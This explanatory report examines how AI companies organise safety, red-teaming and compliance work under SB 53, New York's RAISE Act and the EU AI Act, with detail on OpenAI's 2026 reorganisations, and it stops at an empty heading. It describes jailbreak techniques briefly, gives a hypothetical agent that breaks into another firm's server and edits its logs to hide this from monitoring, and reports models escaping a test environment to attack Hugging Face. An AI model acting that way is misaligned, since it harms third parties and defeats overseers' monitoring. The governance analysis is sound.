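# Combining safety, red-teaming and regulatory compliance in one governance function at AI companies

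## What the teams do and what merging them means

A company that builds large AI models employs several groups to keep those models from doing damage or breaking the law. The safety team assesses whether a model could cause serious harm and designs safeguards against it. Red-teamers attack or misuse the company's own model to find weaknesses before others do. The compliance function makes sure the company follows the law and its own binding rules, and keeps records that show it does. The legal function, made up of the company's lawyers under the general counsel, advises and defends the company. In siloed governance, these groups work separately, with different records, criteria and superiors. A governance function is the unit or process that brings safety, red-teaming and compliance together for decisions about models.

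The overlap between safety work and compliance work is recent. It began with safety frameworks, in which companies publish how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company voluntarily promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Test results that once mattered mainly to researchers can now also be evidence of whether a company obeyed the law.

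### One model from training to release

Suppose a company is training a model that writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and wants to sell it in two months.

The safety team starts before training ends. Its testers give the model tasks that bear on severe harm, such as planning the synthesis of a toxic agent or breaking into a test network without help. They compare the results with the thresholds in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In the imagined case, the model crosses a threshold in chemistry. The safety team responds with extra training to make the model refuse, a filter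 on questions and answers, and a rule that only vetted customers get the full version.

Red-teamers then try to get past all of this. They wrap the forbidden question in a story, split it into ten harmless-looking pieces, translate it, or pose as a professor facing a deadline. Here, 3 of 200 attempts succeed. Some companies also invite outsiders. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how OpenAI asked external experts to look for ways to misuse the image generator DALL·E 2 before its release.

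The compliance officers list the obligations that apply wherever the company will sell the model. They check that the tests promised in the framework took place, that someone recorded the results with names and dates, and that any document the law requires the company to publish is ready. The lawyers advise on liability and on what the company may say in public. Their advice usually carries legal privilege, the right to withhold from courts and regulators confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice. This confidentiality is hard to reconcile with compliance work, because compliance officers keep records to show them to other people.

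The release decision comes last. It is the formal choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold the model, and who signs off on it depends on the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group reviews two reports, including one on safeguards, assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place), and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These rules date from 2025 and may have changed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version.

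Each group reads the three successful attacks differently. The red-teamers wanted to know whether they could make the model fail, and the attacks show that they can. The safety team asks whether the leaked content could cause harm, so the content matters more to them than the number of leaks. Three vague paragraphs from a textbook are much less worrying than one working procedure. Compliance officers ask whether the framework sets a limit on such failures and whether anyone kept the log of all 200 attempts, so that the company can prove it complied. The lawyers ask what legal consequences the company would face if it released the model knowing about the leaks.

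A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. A company may be free to release a model that its safety team thinks is dangerous, because no rule covers the danger. It may also have to hold back a harmless model because a required document is missing.

### The three lines model

Banks, airlines and most listed companies already have terms for dividing this kind of work. The three lines model separates those who take risks, those who oversee and challenge them, and those who audit both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new text replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for the accounting firm CRI,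 that the core structure stayed the same.

The first line provides the product and manages its risks. Schuett suggests that in an AI company this line consists of the research leads and product managers, and above them the executive in charge of research or product development. They choose the training data, decide how widely to open access, and are responsible for obeying the law. The second line gives them expertise, monitors their work and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether risk controls work.

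*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns roughly one department to each line, with the development department first, the risk management department second and internal audit third. In its 2020 paper, however, the IIA said that the lines were roles and were not meant as parts of an organisation chart. A single team, or even a single person, can hold both first-line and second-line roles. This matters for AI companies because several of the teams in the example have roles in more than one line.

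The safety team is the clearest case. Designing a filter is first-line work because it manages a risk in the product, while judging whether the filter is good enough is second-line work. A safety team that does both assesses its own work. Schuett thought that AI companies "should arguably avoid" giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, and observed that such teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. He was writing the year before Anthropic published its first framework. His observation carries less weight where a framework now makes the safety assessment a formal step before release, since the staff who carry it out can hardly see themselves as outside risk management, but the problem of self-assessment remains.

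Where red-teaming belongs depends on whom the red-teamers work for. If developers use them to find faults while there is still time to fix them, they are part of the first line, where Schuett also puts penetration testing, the equivalent exercise for computer networks. If they work outside the product group and attack the model to check the developers' claims, they are in the second line. The IIA counts testing among second-line tasks, and Schuett lists knowledge of good red-teaming practice as expertise that the second line can supply. He adds that internal audit can engage its own red team to see whether everyone else missed something. The attacks may be identical in all these settings, but who receives the results and who can decide to ignore them will differ.

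Compliance usually counts as second line. The 2013 version of the model put the whole function there, and *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, on The Compliance & Ethics Blog, criticized it for overlooking the compliance officer's role in senior management. Schuett distinguishes the lines by whether staff hold decision power. Lawyers who write an opinion and leave the choice to others are in the second line, while legal or compliance staff who are themselves responsible for ensuring compliance are in the first. By this test, a compliance officer with a veto over releases gains influence but also becomes one of the people who made the decision, so someone else has to check it.

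In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of 14,518 respondents said that their organisation followed the three lines model. Yet he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted it. He also reports familiar criticisms from banking that overseers who work closely with profit-seeking staff pick up their appetite for risk, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The last problem also applies to AI companies, because a compliance officer who cannot test an AI model has to rely on what the testers report. The three lines model is therefore useful for working out who is checking whom, but adopting it on paper is poor evidence that a company is safe.

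The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) allows companies to blend first-line and second-line roles, and it notes that the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines. Internal audit, however, must not give assurance on work for which it is, or recently was, responsible. A governance function that combines the safety, red-teaming and compliance teams is therefore part of management and cannot audit itself.

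### Four things "integration" can mean

When a company announces that it has integrated these teams, it may have done any of four things:

- It may have put one executive over all the teams. This changes the reporting line, the chain of superiors who set a team's budget, pay and priorities and receive its findings. The teams themselves can go on using separate files and separate standards.
- It may have set up one shared process and record. The teams keep their own superiors but enter findings in the same register, on the same scale of severity and to the same deadlines. A step in this direction is the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May, which explains how the company's safety practices line up with Californian and European requirements.
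- It may have created one committee that decides. Members from each team weigh the evidence together and settle whether the model goes out. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls short of this, since it only recommends.
- It may have merged the jobs, so that the same people test models and answer for compliance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a partial example. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept this post to help carry out a safety policy and let staff report possible breaches of that policy to the officer anonymously, which is a typical arrangement in a compliance department.

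A company can have any one of these without the others. Teams that report to the same vice-president may never read each other's findings, and teams that don't may still share a register of every open problem with a model. A committee can meet every week and still work from three incompatible reports. Some of these steps are also harder to undo than others. A company can drop a shared register or dissolve a committee fairly quickly, but after merging the jobs it may have no specialists left in one of them.

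An outsider judging a company therefore learns very little from the word "integrated" until the company explains which of the four it means.

### Two rival mergers

A company can merge its safety team either with legal and compliance, whose staff know what the law requires and don't build the product, or with the researchers who build it. Large companies have recently moved in both directions.

In April 2024 Google moved some of its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* said the move was meant "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people was to leave DeepMind for the global affairs organisation, which would put it closer to lobbying and public policy. Global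 affairs also housed Google's office of compliance and integrity in early 2024, according to a news report that OODA Loop reproduced. Some inside Google feared that the responsibility team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, also mentions concern about access.

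In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams into research, under a new vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team with its own reporting line is more independent, and better able to delay or stop a product, than one inside research.

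In the three lines model, the merger with research puts risk-takers and their overseers under one head, while the merger with compliance keeps overseers together, at least in principle. Google's version fits that description less well because it includes lobbyists, who do not oversee risk, and the IIA classes that kind of support work as first-line. Both moves drew the same complaint about lost independence, although one team moved closer to the researchers and the other moved away from them. Moving a safety team away from the researchers evidently does not make it independent, because independence depends at least as much on who sets the team's budget and who can overrule it.

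Anyone deciding on or judging such a merger faces three questions. Should the company merge the executives, the records, the decision or the jobs, and for which teams? Who should the merged function report to? How can anyone tell whether its findings change releases? Organisation charts are little help with the third question. In August 2026 it was unclear from outside whether OpenAI even still had a preparedness team, the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team was still there.

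## The legal duties the function has to meet

A company has the same legal duties however it arranges its teams. For developers of the most capable models, the main duties come from California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. None of these laws requires a merged governance function, but several of the duties call for knowledge that no single team has, and the EU's rules affect which executive can run such a function.

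### Which laws apply, and since when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company is a large developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, and the fines apply only to them.

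The EU's threshold is ten times lower. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff from the model-testing organisation METR, the AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the chapter, but Meta declined. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

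The EU duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The Commission says the AI Office held technical compliance dialogues with developers during that time. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

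A few days earlier, on 27 July, an amending law called the AI Omnibus entered into force, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It did not change the dates for the duties on the most capable models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a developer deals with one regulator for both its model and the products it builds on that model. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026,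 according to the Commission, and gives red-teamers at companies with image or video models something new to test for.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, a date that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) still listed in late October. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change the text, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled closely on California's law, so summaries of the 2025 text are out of date.

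More changes may follow. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would add checks by third-party verifiers. The Trump administration wants one federal law to replace differing state rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What the laws require, and which team knows the answer

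California and New York both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that is already public in much the same form does not count, so the textbook paragraphs that leaked in the earlier example would fall outside the definition. The Code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

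From these definitions follow duties that draw on different people:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it. Large developers must describe how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The safety team knows whether the thresholds make sense, and the security staff know how well the company guards the weights. Lawyers know what the company binds itself to with each sentence. In both states it must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
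- Report on each new model. By the time of release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card, the technical report many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this. The testers have the results, and compliance officers check that nothing is missing.
- Give the testers what they need. The Code is the most detailed here. Testers should have enough staff and computing power and, where security permits, access to a version of the model with minimal safeguards. It recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. A company that wants to sell its model in two months would have to set aside nearly half of that time. Only the testers can tell whether it was enough.
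- Assess internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. New York will require the same. The safety team writes the assessment, but the researchers who work with unreleased models every day know what those models have access to.
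- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Both states excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Even so, a press officer could break this rule without realising it, so someone who knows the test results has to read public claims before they go out.
- Notify the authorities. Under the EU rules a developer must tell the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. New York will require a disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, with the company's owners and three named contacts. Compliance officers know about these filings, but researchers are the first to know that a training run will cross the EU threshold.

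Security staff and researchers hold some of this knowledge, and neither group belongs to the safety, red-teaming or compliance teams. If the company merged those three teams, it would still depend on people outside the new function for part of its legal work.

### Rules about internal organisation

SB 53 sets very few rules for how a company should organise itself. A company's framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", but the law does not define these practices. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify who makes that decision.

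These items have legal force because a large developer must also comply with its own framework. If a company writes that a compliance officer signs off on every risk assessment before release, skipping even one sign-off breaks the law and risks a fine of up to $1 million. A company that writes only that it has suitable governance gives the Attorney General almost nothing to enforce. The law thus gives companies a reason to describe their governance vaguely, though that is the part of the framework that matters most for this subject. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the regime "foundational but limited" and asks whether a law based on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk.

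New York's version may leave less room for this. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each item, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches them. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, but it has no explicit power to prescribe an organisation chart. The closest thing to a required job is the named contact responsible for receiving the office's inquiries.

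The Code of Practice is much more specific. Its commitment on allocating responsibility for systemic risk distinguishes four roles:

- Oversight means supervising how the company handles the risk. A board committee or another suitable independent body should do this.
- Ownership means managing the risk itself. It belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
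- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, which includes carrying out risk assessments.
- Assurance means telling the board, or a similar body, whether the arrangement is adequate. Internal audit usually does this, with outside help where appropriate.

The roles of ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance match the three lines model almost exactly, with the board's oversight above them. The Code describes how a company can assign these roles so that regulators will presume it has met this part of the commitment. One condition directly affects mergers of functions in larger companies, where the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business activities that may produce systemic risk.

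A chief risk officer who runs safety, red-teaming and compliance together would meet this condition, but a head of research who runs them would not. OpenAI's decision in July to put its safety teams into research, under a vice-president of research and safety, does not in itself breach the Code, because another executive could hold the monitoring role and a company may also show in some other way that it meets the commitment. But if the vice-president's job includes responsibility for research of that kind, OpenAI would need to be able to name someone else for the role.

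According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the rest of the commitment requires signatories to give their risk management teams suitable resources, let staff openly discuss and challenge decisions about risk, and maintain channels for raising concerns. Signatories must also keep risk management staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. Tying safety staff's bonuses to a launch date would be hard to reconcile with the requirement on incentives, whichever department they work in.

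So a company can comply with all three sets of rules while keeping its safety, red-teaming and compliance teams separate. It can also merge them, provided that research and product heads do not monitor themselves and someone else provides the assurance. Law firms sometimes recommend closer cooperation as a way to meet the law, but the rules do not require it. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, for example, suggests a working group on AI safety and compliance with members from legal, AI research and security.

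### Deadlines and penalties

The rules on reporting incidents give companies less discretion. The table draws on the texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and on the EU deadlines listed by Kodama and Chen.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | EU, Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
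| First report | 15 days after the company discovers a critical safety incident | 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
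| If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional amendments | Optional amendments | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

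The EU's percentage exceeds its fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, several hundred times the most that California can collect for one violation. The financial risk in the two states is small for companies of this size. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, and New York's law expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

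### Worked example: an agent breaks into another company's server

Suppose that in February 2027 a company is using one of its own agents internally to test software. The company sells the underlying model in the EU, California and New York, and it has signed the Code. On day 0 the agent finds a password in some public code, uses it to get into a logistics firm's server, and copies customer files.

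On day 1, an automated alert about a break-in reaches the security team. In a company with siloed governance, the safety and compliance teams don't know about it yet. If the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must file the EU report within five days of learning that its model was involved, which means by day 6.

In California and New York, the copying of customer files may not need to be reported, because it fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident that both states recognise. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which suggests harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The third is loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around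 controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

On day 3 a member of the safety team reads the agent's logs and finds that the agent edited them to hide the break-in from the company's monitoring. This might be an incident of the last kind, and it takes at least two teams to decide. The safety team has to judge what the deception shows about the model and whether it could happen again with worse results, while the lawyers have to judge what "materially" means in the statute.

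New York's deadline leaves little time for that discussion. The 72 hours start when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a regulator could well argue that the company learned them when its safety researcher did. The report would then be due on day 6, even if the lawyers first hear of the logs on day 5. In California, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident, which gives it until day 18, or day 16 if the Attorney General counts from the first alert.

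On day 5, the logistics firm calls to say that the server also schedules oxygen deliveries to hospitals and that the agent has corrupted the next day's list. If the company has concluded that this is a critical safety incident, it has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority in either state. If the disruption to the hospitals is serious, the EU's two-day deadline also starts, and the company can cover the disruption in the report it already has to file. The company may have to notify the AI Office, New York's new office and an emergency authority by day 6.

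The reports themselves differ a good deal. California and New York use the same four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons why it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain statement of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model, which in this case it was

Three of these take a few minutes, while the reasons require the safety team and the lawyers to have finished their discussion.

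EU reports must contain the chain of events, a root-cause analysis, any patterns the company has found in monitoring the model since its release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The security team can reconstruct the events, but the safety team has to explain why the agent edited its logs. That may take weeks, so the explanation can go in a follow-up report. If the company resolves the incident on day 20, its final report is due by day 80. Compliance officers also need to check that all the reports are consistent, because a careless reassurance in one of them could count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

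Lawyers may hesitate to put so much in writing. Both states reduce that concern by exempting incident reports from public records requests, but the authorities may share the reports with other government bodies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a procedure that would suit this case. Under the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff triage and investigate an event using broad definitions chosen for operational decisions, before the company analyses whether any law requires a report. An employee who sees an alert can therefore raise it without knowing the four statutory categories. The plan still depends on someone with legal knowledge seeing the facts early enough, and the published text gives no internal deadline for that.

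### Two frameworks in one company

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. A company could therefore have tried to use its existing safety framework as its legal document, but OpenAI and Anthropic each kept the existing framework for their own standards and wrote another for regulators.

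OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code.

The Frontier Governance Framework uses the legal threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The 2025 version of the voluntary Preparedness Framework covered much larger disasters, with thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 200 people would therefore come under the Frontier Governance Framework only. However, that framework applies only to models that the laws cover, which depends largely on computing power. The Preparedness Framework has no computing threshold,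 so it alone might cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure. The document sets three tiers of increasing capability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing before it.

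Several parts of the company share responsibility for the document. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the Safety Advisory Group and the executive leadership can all propose changes. The legal function oversees the process and helps determine which updates the company must make. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the Code. The Irish board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The published text does not assign the Code's other three roles, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for detail on deployment decisions.

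It makes sense for lawyers to manage a document meant to satisfy the law, but they have a reason to put little in it, because the company can be in breach of any promise it contains. How much this reduces safety depends on whether the safety team can still make stricter promises elsewhere and get the company to keep them.

Anthropic separated legal compliance from its voluntary policy earlier. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as its compliance framework for that law and other regulatory requirements. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

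The definitions differ here too. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and Anthropic leaves the statutory thresholds to separate documents. The lists of risks overlap only partly. According to a summary last updated in July (Anthropic, 2026), the voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyber offence, nuclear and radiological weapons and harmful manipulation, but not automated research. As a result, Anthropic's staff assess the risk that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which the company considers one of the most serious, mainly under the voluntary policy, which no regulator enforces.

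The voluntary policy is also easier to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026. SB 53 would require a public justification for every material change to the compliance framework, but not for changes to a policy that a company keeps outside that framework. Companies with no framework have less to choose between, and many will probably start from a template such as the one METR (2025) based mainly on the Code.

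A voluntary policy can still expose a company to legal liability. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its official framework, and neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Responsible Scaling Policy has that status. But the law's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the claim appears. A company that publishes a strict voluntary policy knowing that its staff do not follow it could be liable for the claim.

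## How AI companies arrange the work now

Companies can be compared by where their safety, red-teaming and compliance staff work, whom those staff report to, who approves a release, and what the board sees. OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has published its decision rules in some detail and journalists followed its reorganisations closely in 2026.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

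An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out how the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model. The group receives a report on what the model can do and another on safeguards. The safeguards report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the measures against each, gives evidence that those measures work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release. Its requests should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It may also ask outside specialists, for instance in biology, for an opinion on the evidence.

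OpenAI's Leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. It can decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster".

In the earlier example of the chemistry model, 3 of 200 attacks succeeded. If the advisory group asked for two more weeks of tests because one leaked answer was a working procedure, the chief executive could agree, or could accept the residual risk and release the model on schedule. The framework forbids the release of a "High" model without sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive makes the final decision on what is sufficient. The company must document the group's recommendation and reasoning,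 and any employee can ask for a summary of the recommendation and the test results, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Staff could therefore find out that the chief executive had gone against the advice, though perhaps only after the release.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board gets "visibility into processes". It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The appendix doesn't require the board to approve a model before release, so the board's influence depends on how early the committee learns of a problem and whether it asks about it. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee's job was to oversee major model releases. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who would have been overseeing his own decisions. He had left the committee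 by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

These documents cover red-teaming in several places. The Preparedness Framework includes it as one way to test safeguards, for example by measuring how often attackers with given resources succeed. OpenAI also uses outside testers when it decides that a release warrants them and good ones are available. Red-teaming of the company's own computer systems is part of its information security programme. The officials who can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators, do not include a head of red-teaming.

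Compliance is separate from safety. OpenAI lists a chief compliance officer and a general counsel as separate posts, and it uses legal and compliance reviews to check that the risk management functions follow the framework. The document does not specify whom the compliance officer reports to, so an outsider would have to ask in order to judge that officer's independence.

### OpenAI's reporting lines in 2026

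The safety teams' reporting line changed twice between March and July, while the published decision rules stayed the same.

In March, Altman told staff that he would stop overseeing the safety and security teams directly so that he could concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president. The Information first reported the change, and the details here come second-hand from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. Chen was a natural choice in one respect, since OpenAI had already given him the task of advancing both capability and safety (*Leadership updates*, 2025). But the change also put the people who assess the models' dangers under the executive in charge of building stronger models.

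In July the company put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, who saw Chen's memo to staff, reported that the safety teams would answer to her. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head, reporting to Glaese. In about four months, the safety teams had moved from the chief executive's direct oversight to a vice president's.

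Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and had far less time between releases, which he said created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A safety team that first sees a model at the end of a short cycle has little time to get anything changed, so it makes sense to involve the team earlier. But that doesn't explain why the team needed the same boss as the researchers, since Chen could have given it early access to models and a place in planning meetings without changing who it reported to.

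In the same week, Brockman took on sales strategy. He was already leading the product teams in place of an executive on medical leave. If the security team still reported to him, the executive overseeing it was also responsible for getting products to customers.

OpenAI had tried something similar before. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. It had also closed several specialist teams:

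- The Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power, ended in May 2024 after both its leaders left.
- The AGI Readiness team followed in October 2024, when its leader resigned.
- The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026.

These changes mean that an organisation chart of OpenAI goes out of date quickly, and that a promise tied to one team can lapse when the team is disbanded. They don't prove that OpenAI did less safety work, because staff can continue it elsewhere in the company.

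The third change is in dispute. The Preparedness team had been central to OpenAI's process since 2023. According to OpenAI, the first version of the framework made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasts of severe risks, and for combining the results in regular reports to the advisory group. On 17 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had closed the team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had reportedly taken over its subjects, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The reported reason was streamlining before a stock market listing.

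OpenAI answered the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The two sides agree, as Constantin points out, that different people now lead the work on each risk, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. Who combines their findings matters more for the release decision. A model slightly below the thresholds for both cyber offence and self-improvement may be more dangerous than either result suggests, and someone has to notice this. On OpenAI's account, that person would presumably be Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

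Many of the people who knew the old process have left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the head of ethics and the chief futurist, along with Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Agarwal was running the Safety Advisory Group in the spring of 2025, but the chair is supposed to rotate, so someone else may have held it by 2026.

The latest changes came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new monitoring system for training and testing. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected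 to pause the activity. A company can set up a shared process like this without merging any teams. On paper, it gives staff a clearer power to stop an activity than the advisory group has to stop a release.

OpenAI also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that type on hold. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say who made these decisions or whether the advisory group recommended them. It also doesn't mention any change to the advisory group or the board committee, although the company promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of that document dates from 2023, and OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack.

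### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

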